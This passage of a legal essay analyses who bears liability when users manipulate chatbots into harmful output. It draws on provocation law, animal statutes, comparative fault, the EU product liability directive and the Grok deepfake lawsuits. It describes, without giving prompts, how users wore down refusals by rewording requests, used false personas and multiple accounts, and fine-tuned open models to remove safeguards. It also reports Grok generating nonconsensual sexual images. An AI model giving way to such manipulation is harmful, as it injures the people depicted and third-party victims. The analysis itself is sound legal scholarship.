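A developer's best reply is that developers have a weakness too, because nobody knows how to build a perfect safeguard. The law does not expect people to have perfect self-control, so it would be odd to expect developers to have perfect control of a machine that even they do not fully understand. The Munich court accepted that researchers have found no method that completely prevents a model from repeating its training data in response to all kinds of prompts. Google's lawyer similarly acknowledged at the hearing in Luxembourg that statistical systems cannot entirely rule this out, as Eunseo Hong of Courthouse News reported.

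The reply that no developer can build a perfect model has some merit. A company that tested its model thoroughly, fixed what it found and was then beaten by a new technique is less to blame than one that never tested. But negligence law already allows for this, since it requires reasonable care, not perfection. The reply also has little to do with manipulation. Chatbots sometimes invent crimes when people ask innocent questions, and no developer can entirely prevent that. If unavoidable imperfection excuses the company, it does so whether or not the user was attacking the model.

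Blame also depends on whether someone knew of his weakness beforehand. A driver who has his first seizure at the wheel is usually blameless. If he knows that he has seizures and drives anyway, we blame him for setting out, even though he cannot control the seizure itself. Developers are in the position of the driver who knows. They know before release that some users will get past the safeguards, and they can still decide what the model learns, who may use it and how closely to watch for abuse.

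The Munich court accepted that OpenAI could not prevent every repetition, but held that the company had been at least negligent, and found that it had known about memorisation in its models since 2021 at the latest. GEMA had pointed out that OpenAI could have bought licences for the lyrics or removed duplicate texts from the training data more effectively. OpenAI asked for a large security payment to cover its losses if it had to withdraw the models. The court answered that the company could reasonably train a new one, which OpenAI had said would take six months.

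### Three users

Suppose three people each want to know how to start a certain make of car without its key. Each gets accurate instructions from an AI model and uses them to steal a car, and the car's owner sues the developer.

Marta is to blame for stealing the car, but her question was not adversarial prompting, because she simply asked and did not manipulate the developer's model into helping her. Her question did cause the answer, which might have been enough for provocation in English law after 1957. But if a plain question were enough here, companies could blame users for every answer a chatbot gives. German courts have been unsympathetic to companies in similar cases. Moody (2026) reports in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* that when Google's AI summaries falsely linked two publishers to scams in response to certain searches, another Munich judgment treated the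 summaries as Google's own content.

Joel asks the same question and the chatbot refuses. He says he is a locksmith, then a novelist, then the owner of the car, and rewords the request 30 times in one evening until he gets an answer. xAI has described a Grok user who wore down the chatbot's refusals in much the same way. Joel is the closest of the three to a provoker, because he knew the developer did not want him to have the instructions and because the pressure built up over time, as Pryce's mockery of Hale did.

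But earlier restraint would probably help Hale more than it helps the developer. If Hale had ignored 30 insults before he swung the stool, a jury would probably have thought better of him, because his patience would have shown ordinary self-control. When a chatbot refuses the same person 30 times, the developer has had 30 signs that somebody is trying to get something dangerous. It could have ended the conversation, limited the number of attempts or had a person review it. Joel's persistence made him easier to notice, though if he had spread his attempts over 30 accounts, the developer might have had no practical way to connect them.

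Under the Munich court's approach, the developer would probably keep control of Joel's output, because he supplied none of the instructions. The ruling against Suno supports the same conclusion, although Suno's system had not refused GEMA's requests. Neither judgment settles whether a user takes control by defeating refusals, and a court that gave weight to the remark about provoked outputs could still decide that Joel had done so.

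Ines downloads a model that its developer has released for anyone to use. She trains it further on her own computer, which removes most of its refusals, and then asks her question once. The argument that the user has taken control is strongest in her case. The Munich court relied on OpenAI running the models itself, whereas here the developer runs nothing, sees no prompts and cannot cut her off. If she offers her version to other people, she becomes a deployer, and arguably a developer too.

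Yet she resembles a provoker less than Joel does. Provocation undermines a person's self-control and leaves him to act. Ines removed the safeguard, much as someone might take the guard off a power saw, rather than putting pressure on it until it failed. Any responsibility the developer still has is for releasing a model that contained the instructions, knowing that users could easily strip out the refusals. The developer made that choice before Ines had downloaded anything, so she cannot have provoked it.

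## How civil law treats provoked harm and shared fault

The owner of the stolen car is suing for money, and civil courts have their own rules about provocation. These rules are closer to the AI companies' argument than murder law because they determine how much one party owes another. Civil courts also have to divide losses among several people who helped cause them, which murder trials never do.

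### Damages for assault

In *Fontin v Katapodis* (1962), a man hit another with a wooden T-square, which broke on his shoulder without doing much harm. The other man, who had been working with glass, threw a sharp piece at his attacker and injured him severely. The attacker sued, and the trial judge put his loss at £2,850 but awarded only £2,000 because he had provoked the throw. The High Court of Australia raised the award to the full £2,850.

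The judges separated compensation from punishment. Compensatory damages cover the claimant's loss. A court can add aggravated damages if the defendant behaved brutally or spitefully, and exemplary damages, also called punitive damages, to punish a conscious disregard of the claimant's rights. Justice Owen held that the claimant's own conduct could reduce exemplary damages, but that this rule "has no application to damages awarded by way of compensation". Owen gave no reason, as Blay complains in *Provocation in Tort Liability*. Justice McTiernan cited at least twelve conflicting authorities and said only that he was "inclined" not to reduce compensation.

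The case for punishing a defendant depends on how badly he behaved, and provocation may make his behaviour less blameworthy. But an injury costs the same to treat whether or not the injured person started the quarrel.

Five years later the Court of Appeal adopted the Australian rule for England in *Lane v Holloway* (1967). Lane, who was 64, called a café owner's wife a "monkey-faced tart". Her husband, Holloway, who was 23, came out and stood so close that Lane expected a blow and punched him on the shoulder. Holloway hit him in the eye. Lane needed 19 stitches and spent a month in hospital. The trial judge awarded him £75 and said he would have awarded much more if Lane had not insulted the wife, challenged Holloway to a fight and struck first. The Court of Appeal raised the award to £300. Lord Denning said that provocation could cancel aggravated damages but could not reduce "the real damages".

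Denning was less sure when the claimant's side had behaved worse. In *Murphy v Culhane* (1976), a widow sued a man who had killed her husband with a plank, allegedly while the husband and others were attacking him. Denning thought the husband's conduct might be serious enough to reduce her damages. *The Role of Contributory Negligence in Claims for Assault and Battery* (Fordham, 2012) describes several later decisions that accepted this approach, including two in which a Northern Irish judge cut the damages of rioters injured by plastic baton rounds.

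The Court of Appeal rejected the approach in *Pritchard v Co-operative Group* (2011), holding that the English statute on contributory negligence does not apply to assault and battery. Debbie Pritchard, a shop worker, had shouted abuse at her manager after he refused her a day off, and he gripped her arms to make her leave. The trial judge found "a degree of provocation". As Fordham explains, the Court of Appeal reasoned that Parliament had passed the statute to help claimants whose own carelessness would once have barred them from recovering any damages, and victims of battery had never faced that bar. England therefore has much the same rule as Australia, although Fordham thinks it will produce unjust results.

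Blay also argues that a claimant who deliberately invites violence should lose part of his compensation, just as a claimant who carelessly contributes to an accident does. His example is the Tasmanian case of *Downham v Bellette* (1986), in which a man had been defecating on a neighbour's driveway during a 16-year feud. Two of the defendants caught him doing it one Sunday morning, took a rifle from him and beat him, fracturing his ribs. The judge refused him aggravated damages but ordered them to pay $3,500 in general damages for the battery, among other sums.

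This is a reasonable complaint on behalf of provoked neighbours, but AI developers do not need the reform. A defendant who commits an intentional wrong such as battery cannot plead contributory negligence. A developer whose chatbot gives out dangerous instructions has usually been careless at worst, so it can already ask for reduced damages if the injured person was partly to blame. In murder law, by contrast, provocation helped only people who had killed intentionally.

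The distinction would probably survive even if courts began to treat models more like people. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that when a model does something that closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime, the claimant should be able to reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. But the claim would still be for negligence, and the developer could still argue that the claimant was also at fault.

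*Fontin* might help a developer that faced exemplary damages. *The Rarity of Punitive Damages* reports that Australian courts seldom award them, but can do so in product liability cases, though not for defamation. Barry Nilsson's *Honest belief is no absolute defence* (2026) reports a 2026 case about tear gas in a youth detention centre, in which the High Court held that an institution cannot escape exemplary damages just because its staff honestly believed they were acting lawfully. If a company had shown callous disregard for its users' safety, a court could consider the claimant's manipulation of the chatbot when deciding on exemplary damages. Under *Fontin* only the claimant's own conduct counts, so manipulation by somebody else would not help the company.

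### Provoked animals

A dog bite is a closer comparison than a fight, because the owner pays for how the dog reacted to someone else's actions. Many legislatures make owners strictly liable but exempt them when someone provoked the dog.

Section 25 of New South Wales' *Companion Animals Act 1998* makes a dog's owner liable for bodily injury the dog causes by attacking someone. In the version in force in 2012 and 2013, the owner was not liable if "intentional provocation" by anyone other than the owner or the owner's employees or agents had "wholly induced" the attack and the dog was reacting immediately to it. The equivalent Illinois statute, *Animal attacks or injuries*, makes the owner pay for the full injury if the animal attacks "without provocation" and the victim was behaving peaceably in a place where he was allowed to be.

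Provocation is much broader in Illinois. The state's model jury instructions, Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003), define it as any action, "whether intentional or unintentional", that would reasonably be expected to make a normal animal react in a similar way. A child who trips over a sleeping dog may therefore have provoked it in Illinois, but not in New South Wales. In Illinois the victim must also prove that there was no provocation.

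Both rules can defeat a claim by someone who did nothing to the dog. The New South Wales exception covers provocation by anyone other than the owner's household staff and agents, and the Illinois instructions cover provocation by the injured person "or another". If a stranger kicks a dog and it bites a passer-by, the passer-by may have no claim under either rule. These rules are the best civil law precedent for a developer that wants to blame a user for harm to somebody else.

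The New South Wales provocation exception protects owners less than it seems to, because it removes only the strict liability that section 25 creates. An injured passer-by can still sue the owner for negligence, for example for leaving a nervous dog untied outside a school. If Ryan Calo is right that American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, a developer seeking a similar exception would be asking for relief from a liability it does not have, and would still face the negligence claim.

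A model is comparable to a dog up to a point, since neither is a legal person and either can do harm that nobody ordered. Illinois treats anyone who keeps, harbours or looks after an animal as its owner, and a similar definition would fit a deployer that runs someone else's model.

But a developer has more control over a chatbot than a dog's owner usually has over the dog's temperament, because the developer trains the model and decides what it should refuse. A chatbot that answers a manipulative prompt is also performing its ordinary function, unlike a kicked dog, which bites because it is hurt or frightened. And few dog owners invite the public to do what they like to the animal. A developer that offers a chatbot to millions of strangers is more like the owner of a petting zoo, who should expect some visitors to pull the animals' tails.

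The owner's knowledge also matters under Illinois common law, which exists alongside the statute. The owner of a dog or other domestic animal is strictly liable if he knew it was dangerous, and the keeper of a bear is liable because everyone knows that bears are dangerous. Developers know that some users will get past their safeguards, so they resemble the owner of a dog that has bitten before. Even so, a visitor who deliberately provokes a bear cannot recover damages from its keeper. The animal cases therefore give a developer a respectable argument against a user who manipulated a model and was harmed by the output.

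A developer would have more difficulty with the words "wholly induced". Grok's users, for example, did not wholly induce its praise of Hitler, since xAI's own update helped cause it. The same New South Wales Act makes it easier for a dog's owner to avoid a fine than to avoid compensating the person bitten. Under its criminal provisions, an owner commits no offence if the attack resulted from someone's having "teased, mistreated, attacked or otherwise provoked" the dog. The provocation need not be the whole cause.

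### Dividing a loss

A rule that makes the owner liable for all of the harm or none of it is crude when both sides are at fault. English law used to treat careless claimants in the same way. Until 1945, contributory negligence defeated a claim entirely, even if the claimant had been only slightly careless. Parliament then told courts to reduce the damages by whatever was "just and equitable having regard to the claimant's share in the responsibility". Most common law jurisdictions now have some version of this approach, known as comparative fault, though many American states still give nothing to a claimant who was more than half to blame.

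Comparative fault can apply when the claimant acted deliberately and the defendant was only careless. Fordham notes that in *Reeves*, where the English police negligently failed to prevent a detainee's suicide, the House of Lords upheld the claim but halved the damages. A court could similarly reduce the damages of a user who deliberately defeated a chatbot's safeguards and came to harm.

Comparative fault divides a loss between claimant and defendant, but other rules apply when two defendants have injured a third person. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the whole loss from either defendant. The defendant who pays can then claim contribution, meaning the other defendant's share of the loss. Under several-only liability, which Australian lawyers call proportionate liability, each defendant owes only their own share, and the injured person must collect the shares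 separately.

Under either joint and several or several-only liability, each defendant ends up bearing his own share if everyone can pay. If one defendant has no money or cannot be found, joint and several liability makes the other defendant cover the missing share, while several-only liability leaves the injured person with that loss. People who misuse chatbots will often be unable to pay for serious harm, so the choice between these rules matters more to victims than most arguments about blame.

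Some places apply joint liability to some losses and limit liability for others to each person's share. California voters decided in 1986 that people who share fault for an injury remain jointly liable for financial losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but that each owes only their own share of the damages for pain and distress.

Courts also have no exact way to calculate each party's share. A user who intends to hurt someone is more culpable than an engineer who neglected a test, but a jury cannot work out from that whether the user's share should be 60% or 95%. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) suggests that courts use the log of the interaction to find where an AI agent departed from what the user had authorised. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and while he slept it committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000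 Swiss francs. A log would help to show that he had authorised the agent to make contact on his behalf but not to commit him to the payment.

Logs also give courts better evidence than they had in the old provocation trials, where the accused was often the only surviving witness to what the victim had said. If the developer has kept the conversation, a court can read what the user typed and count the model's refusals. But the developer normally holds that record, so a claimant needs a way to get it.

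### Article 13 of the EU directive

The European Union treats the third person's conduct differently from the injured person's. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products without proof of carelessness, and it expressly covers software. The directive's introductory recitals treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024).

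Under Article 13(1), a manufacturer's liability "is not reduced or disallowed" when both a defect and a third party's act caused the damage. A hacker who exploited a flaw in a car's software would be a third party, and it seems that a user who talked a chatbot into helping him injure someone would be one too. The manufacturer can still seek contribution from the third party where national law allows it. Under Article 13(2), liability "may be reduced or disallowed" if the injured person was also at fault.

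New South Wales made the opposite choice for dogs, where a stranger's provocation can defeat an innocent victim's strict liability claim. The difference is probably because a manufacturer can spread the cost of injuries over all its customers, while most dog owners can't.

Article 13 applies only if the claimant first shows that the product was defective, meaning that it did not provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect". Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's "reasonably foreseeable use". A developer could argue that a chatbot that produces harmful output only after weeks of expert manipulation is as safe as a person is entitled to expect. The user's conduct can therefore affect whether a court finds a defect, but once the court has found one, that conduct cannot reduce an innocent victim's compensation.

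Several other provisions bear on adversarial prompting:

- A developer cannot use its terms of service to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person (Article 15).
- If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include conversation logs. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise (Articles 9 and 10).
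- Two companies that are both liable for the same damage can each be made to pay all of it (Article 12). A bank that put its own name on another company's chatbot could count as a manufacturer too.
- Someone who substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes a manufacturer (Article 8). Ines would be one if she sold her version. The original developer could say that the defect did not exist when it released the model, and a claimant could reply that refusals which are so easy to remove were the defect.

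The directive allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. It would not have covered Robby Starbuck's claim for harm to his reputation or GEMA's copyright claim. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

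The new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Many summaries give the date as 9 December, as in the original text, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved it a day earlier. Products already on the market by then remain under a 1985 directive, which made the same distinction between third parties and injured people. Article 13 therefore continues a principle that has applied to European manufacturers for about 40 years.

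### What California's AB 316 leaves open

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) addresses a different excuse by barring defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. Because the bill covers users as well as developers, neither can use this excuse when both are defendants.

Legislators were mostly guarding against a future problem. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no case in which a defendant had succeeded with this defence, but described Air Canada's attempt to use it. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay the passenger $812.02 in damages and fees.

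Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill. They feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even evidence showing that somebody else was at fault. In September 2025 the Senate amended the bill to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. As enacted, it preserves "any other affirmative defense", including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and other evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

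In California, a company can therefore still blame a manipulative user. It can argue that the user was mostly at fault, that nobody could have foreseen the user's act, or that the act was a superseding cause, which ended the company's responsibility. It can also plead misuse, as OpenAI has in a suicide case. The bill does not endorse these arguments or specify how much weight they deserve. As Yao observes, it does not settle how to divide responsibility between user and developer.

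It should, however, prevent a less obvious version of the excluded defence, in which a company might ask a jury to assign 50% of the blame to the user, 30% to the model's unpredictable behaviour and only 20% to itself. The bill allows evidence about the fault of other people and entities, and a model is presumably neither, so the jury would have to divide all the fault among those who built, modified or used the model.

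### One loss under each rule

Suppose a user persuades a chatbot to give instructions it had refused to give, follows them and injures his neighbour, Ruth. Her loss is $1,000,000. A court finds the user 70% at fault and the developer 30%, and the user has no money. In a second case, the user injures only himself, also at a loss of $1,000,000, and the court finds him 40% at fault and the developer 60%. The table shows what the developer would owe in each case, excluding punitive damages. It includes the dog rules by analogy, because no court has applied them to a chatbot.

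| Rule | Ruth is injured | The user is injured |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |
| Several-only liability | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| California's mixed rule, if $600,000 of the loss is financial | $720,000 | $600,000 |
| EU directive, if the chatbot was defective | $1,000,000 | Probably $600,000, but the court has discretion |
| *Fontin*, if the developer had intended the harm | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
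| Illinois dog rule, if the user provoked the chatbot | Nothing | Nothing |
| New South Wales dog rule | Nothing if the user wholly induced the output, otherwise $1,000,000 | Nothing if he wholly induced it, otherwise $600,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the developer pays Ruth the full $1 million and can seek $700,000 of it from the user, but he has no money. Under several-only liability, the developer pays only its 30% share, so Ruth goes without the other $700,000, although she did nothing wrong. Under California's mixed rule, the developer pays all $600,000 of her financial loss and 30% of the remaining $400,000, which is $120,000, so Ruth goes without $280,000.

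In the second case the developer is the only defendant, so it owes its 60% whether liability is joint or several. A deliberate wrongdoer would owe the full amount under *Fontin*, because the user's provocation could reduce only the punitive damages. In New South Wales, the owner's complete defence would probably fail, because a finding that the developer was 60% at fault would be hard to reconcile with a finding that the user had wholly induced the output. The ordinary reduction for contributory negligence would then apply.

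The table also gives some idea of how much a developer can save by emphasising how badly a user behaved. If the developer persuades the court to raise the user's share of fault in Ruth's case from 70% to 95%, it owes her $50,000 instead of $300,000 under several-only liability. Under joint and several liability, it still owes her $1,000,000 and gains only a larger claim against a man who cannot pay. When the user is the person injured, each extra percentage point of fault assigned to him saves the developer $10,000. If his share rose from 40% to 60%, his damages would fall to $400,000, or to nothing in states that bar claimants who are more than half to blame.

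## When the user harms someone else

In the worked example, Ruth can collect from the developer only if a court finds it liable. The developer may argue that it is not liable because the user's crime, not the chatbot, injured her. If the court agrees that the crime was a superseding cause, meaning one that ended the developer's responsibility, the developer pays nothing. This argument is therefore worth more to a developer than any dispute about percentages of fault.

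### When a later crime ends responsibility

Suppose a landlord ignores a broken lock on the front door of a block of flats, and a burglar walks in and attacks a tenant. The burglar is much more to blame than the landlord. But the reason to repair a lock is to keep burglars out, so it would be strange if a burglar's arrival ended the landlord's responsibility. Now suppose the landlord neglects the boiler instead, the tenant spends a cold night in a hotel, and a thief attacks her there. She would not have been in the hotel if the boiler had worked, but protecting tenants from thieves is not a reason to repair a boiler, so the landlord is not liable for the attack.

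The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out this rule in section 449 of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965). If the likelihood of a third person's act is "the hazard or one of the hazards which makes the actor negligent", the careless party remains liable even if that act was a crime. Restatements do not bind courts, but American judges often follow them.

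California's Supreme Court took a similar view in *Weirum v RKO General* (1975). A radio station had offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing each other to reach him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station blamed the teenagers, but the court upheld the jury's verdict against the station because the contest had made that kind of reckless driving likely.

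In product liability cases, courts ask about foreseeable misuse, which is use that goes against the maker's instructions but that the maker could reasonably have expected. For example, people stand on chairs to change light bulbs. If a chair collapses under someone doing this, the maker can't defend itself just by saying that chairs are for sitting on, but it would have a good defence if the owner had used the chair to prop up a car.

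Companies and claimants can still disagree about how precisely the company had to foresee the act. Courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, so a developer need not have foreseen the exact words a particular user would type, just as the landlord did not need to know which burglar would come or on what night. A developer that trains its model to refuse certain requests expects some users to make them. This foresight only establishes that the developer had to take reasonable care, and the refusals are also evidence that it took some, so using the precaution as evidence against the developer is less unfair than it may seem.

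Even if the landlord is liable, the burglar's guilt could reduce the tenant's compensation under several-only liability. The worse the crime the lock should have prevented, the less the landlord would owe. The Institute avoids this result in section 14 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000). Anyone liable for failing to protect a person from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must pay the wrongdoer's share as well as their own.

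Not every state agrees. In *Weidenfeller v Star and Garter* (1991), a man attacked a bar customer in the car park, and the jury put 75% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the bar and 5% on the customer. A California appeal court held that the bar owed only 20% of the damages for pain and distress.

### How Grok came to produce the images

Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of X could have Grok edit images posted on the platform, according to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026). Users could take a stranger's photograph, ask Grok to undress the person and share the result on X. Around 9 January, xAI restricted image generation to paying users, and on 14 January X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from putting real people in revealing clothing. Two days later, *The Guardian* reported that its journalists could still turn photographs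 of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis and post the videos on X.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, or nearly 190 a minute. It estimated that 23,338 of them appeared to depict children. The group classified a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X in that period and scaled up the results. The figure for children therefore rests on about 100 sampled images and could easily be a fifth too high or too low.

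The larger figure is more precise but includes images that may have wronged nobody. The researchers counted people in swimwear as sexualised, and they did not look at the prompts, so some images will have shown invented people or people who had consented. Even if only a tenth showed real people without their consent, that would be 300,000 images, far too many to attribute to a few users who were unusually good at defeating safeguards.

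Musk nevertheless blamed the users. In January he posted that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. He also said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors that Grok had generated.

But Musk had encouraged the craze himself. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, he asked Grok to put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and called the result "perfect". He wronged nobody, since the picture was of him, but his example makes it hard for xAI to claim that it did not expect people to use Grok this way, just as the radio station could hardly claim to be surprised that its listeners drove too fast.

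In November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X and its parent, SpaceX (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). They went beyond alleging encouragement and claimed that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). If they are right, a user who asked Grok for a nude image was not misusing it. But a company can build a feature for nudity without intending people to use it on photographs of their neighbours, so the states may still have to show that such use was foreseeable.

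### *Offlimits v X.AI*

In February 2026, Offlimits, a Dutch non-profit that combats online sexual abuse, sued xAI and two companies that operate X. It asked for an urgent order to stop Grok from undressing people and producing child sexual abuse material. At the March hearing, xAI argued that it could not prevent all abuse of its tools and that the court should not penalise it for what malicious users did (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

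The companies also argued that the user generates the image and merely "uses Grok as a tool". On 26 March the judge, E. A. Messer, held that this argument did not rule out an injunction. Even if xAI was not liable for the images, the court could still order it to prevent them. xAI was "the appropriate party" to prevent them because it controls what Grok can do. Messer left open whether the company was liable for the images alongside the users who made them.

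Offlimits had tested Grok on 9 March and used a photograph of a real man to obtain a video of him undressing. It had not disguised the request or pretended that the man agreed, and Grok had not checked whether he did. The argument about malicious users therefore did not fit this evidence. The companies' lawyers had denied "categorically" that Grok still allowed such images, but the companies had also told the court that complete compliance was technically impossible. Messer thought these positions were inconsistent.

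The companies replied that Grok refused when they repeated Offlimits' prompts on X. Messer found that this did not remove the doubt about the safeguards, which seems right, since a model can refuse a request once and comply with it another time. The companies also admitted that they had not tested prompts that mentioned children's ages, because doing so is illegal. Any developer would face this difficulty, but it left the companies with little support for their claim that Grok could not produce child sexual abuse material.

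Messer prohibited xAI from producing or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from producing or offering child sexual abuse material there. X may not offer Grok on its platform while xAI is violating these prohibitions. Each of the three companies risks a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

This was an interim ruling, so Messer had to decide only whether Offlimits' claims were plausible enough to justify urgent orders, and a court that later hears the full case can disagree. Messer found it sufficiently plausible that the companies were unlawfully and culpably contributing to a climate of online abuse. Offlimits did not ask for damages, so the ruling does not settle what xAI would owe anyone in the images. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*,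 summarises the ruling as requiring both xAI and X to prevent unlawful output even though third parties write the prompts. The companies had four weeks to appeal and do not seem to have done so.

The order is stricter than a negligence rule because it prohibits the images themselves, not just careless safeguards. xAI could in theory owe a penalty even if a very skilful user defeated excellent safeguards. Messer answered that the companies would owe nothing if such images were as impossible as they claimed. That was a fair reply to such a confident denial, but a developer that had been frank about the limits of its safeguards would have a better case for an exception.

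### The suit against Terry Harwood

On 14 July 2026 xAI sued one of its users in a federal court in Texas. The company alleges that Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old from South Carolina, used Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit images, some of them of children. Police had already arrested him on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) describes the suit as apparently the first by an AI company against a user over its own system's output.

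According to xAI, Harwood opened several accounts under false names, and Grok refused his requests because they violated its rules. He then "repeatedly submitted further prompts, with alterations" until he got around the safeguards. If this is true, Harwood is a real example of someone like Joel, the persistent car thief, except that his false names made him harder to notice.

*xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) puts Harwood's alleged use between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026. The companies told Offlimits that they had strengthened the safeguards for children around 4 January and those for real adults by 20 January. If Harwood was still succeeding in February, he had defeated the improved safeguards by rewording his requests, which most people would try first.

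In its complaint, xAI also reports that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. These numbers help xAI argue that it takes reasonable care, but they make it almost impossible to argue that Harwood's conduct was a superseding cause, because a company that reports abuse tens of thousands of times a year must expect more of it.

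xAI relies heavily on a clause in its terms of service that requires users to indemnify it, or reimburse it, for claims arising from their use of Grok. It wants the court to make Harwood cover any claims that his victims bring against the company. Techdirt points out that there was no sign that any of them had sued xAI.

Arguing the user's guilt this way is better than raising it against a victim. If one of the people in the photographs sued xAI and won, she could collect all her damages from xAI, which would bear the risk that Harwood can't pay.

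However, xAI is asking for more than a fair division of the cost, because the clause would make Harwood pay for everything, including any harm that resulted from xAI's own carelessness. In *Ethyl Corp v Daniel Construction* (1987), the Texas Supreme Court held that one party must pay for the other's negligence only if the contract specifically states this. The clause, as Techdirt quotes it, covers privacy claims and harm from content the user generates, but does not mention negligence by xAI. If Texas law applies, Harwood may not have to pay for harm caused by that negligence.

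Other claimants describe users who did not have to wear Grok down. In one suit that Techdirt quotes, a girl from Wyoming alleges that her stepfather made more than 7,000 images from a photograph taken when she was 11. She claims that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than its competitors. If she can prove this, Grok's weak safeguards attracted the wrongdoer, much as a broken lock might attract a burglar.

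### Claims by people in the images

The Labour MP Jess Asato is suing xAI in London for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law, over images including a video that showed her being drugged before a sexual assault. The company, since renamed SpaceXSI, filed its defence on 29 October 2026. It argues that reasonable viewers would recognise the images it left online as fictitious, so they could not breach her privacy. On the data protection claim, it says it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts", according to Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

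Asato's complaint is about what Grok did with users' prompts. She says xAI admits that it rewrote them to add graphic details, gathered images from the internet and published the results from an account it controls. If so, xAI contributed to the content, and the users had even less control over it than someone who asks a chatbot for the lyrics of a named song. The court has not yet ruled.

Claims Journal reports that when Reuters tested Grok in early February, after the new restrictions, it still produced sexualised images of people even when users had warned that the subjects did not consent. It is hard to say that users who disclosed the lack of consent tricked the safeguards.

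Four people are suing xAI in a federal court in San José, California, and want to represent everyone in their position. One, a woman from South Carolina, posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on X on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted an altered version, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Another alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child. Two minors are among the plaintiffs in a separate class action filed in the same court in March, *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026).

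In the first of these cases, xAI argues that the three plaintiffs who use X accepted terms requiring them to sue in northern Texas, because they clicked a button marked "Got it" and kept using their accounts. This argument treats victims as customers, and it can't work against the fourth plaintiff, because nobody alleges that this plaintiff uses X. The judge, P. Casey Pitts, has let the plaintiffs keep their names out of the case. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that in late September a California judge refused to pause or move what appears to be the same case. Neither decision concerns whether xAI is liable.

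The location could affect how much the plaintiffs recover. Humiliation and distress probably account for most of their losses. If Pitts follows *Weidenfeller*, xAI could therefore greatly reduce what it owes by persuading a jury that anonymous users, whom the plaintiffs may never find, deserve most of the blame. Texas could be just as bad for the plaintiffs, because a defendant there generally has to pay the whole loss only if it is more than half responsible.

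The California plaintiffs could avoid this problem by proving that xAI acted intentionally. In *B.B. v County of Los Angeles* (2020), the state's Supreme Court held that defendants who commit intentional wrongs cannot use the rule to reduce what they owe. The plaintiffs therefore have a good reason to argue that xAI meant Grok to undress people, not merely that it neglected to prevent this.

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January over images that Grok had made of her without her consent. The company almost immediately sued her in return, alleging that its terms required her to sue in Texas, according to Fortune (2026). Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v St Clair* records that she called this "jurisdictional bullying" and asked the Texas court to dismiss the suit. In August xAI asked the court to let its suit continue. Neither court seems to have decided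 who is responsible for the images. xAI accuses her of choosing the wrong court but does not accuse her of having asked for the images herself.

Some legislatures have acted without waiting for these cases. Minnesota was the first American state to ban AI-generated fake nudes of this kind, and xAI is challenging the ban as unconstitutional. In September 2026 a federal judge left the ban in force while the challenge continues, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026).

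### The Florida State University shooting

The suit over the shooting at Florida State University raises a different problem, because ChatGPT did not itself produce the injury the way Grok produced the images. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. In its September 2026 motion to dismiss, OpenAI denies foresight and any duty to warn, and neither argument requires that the gunman manipulated ChatGPT. Madison Askins has separately sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in Tallahassee, apparently over the same shooting.

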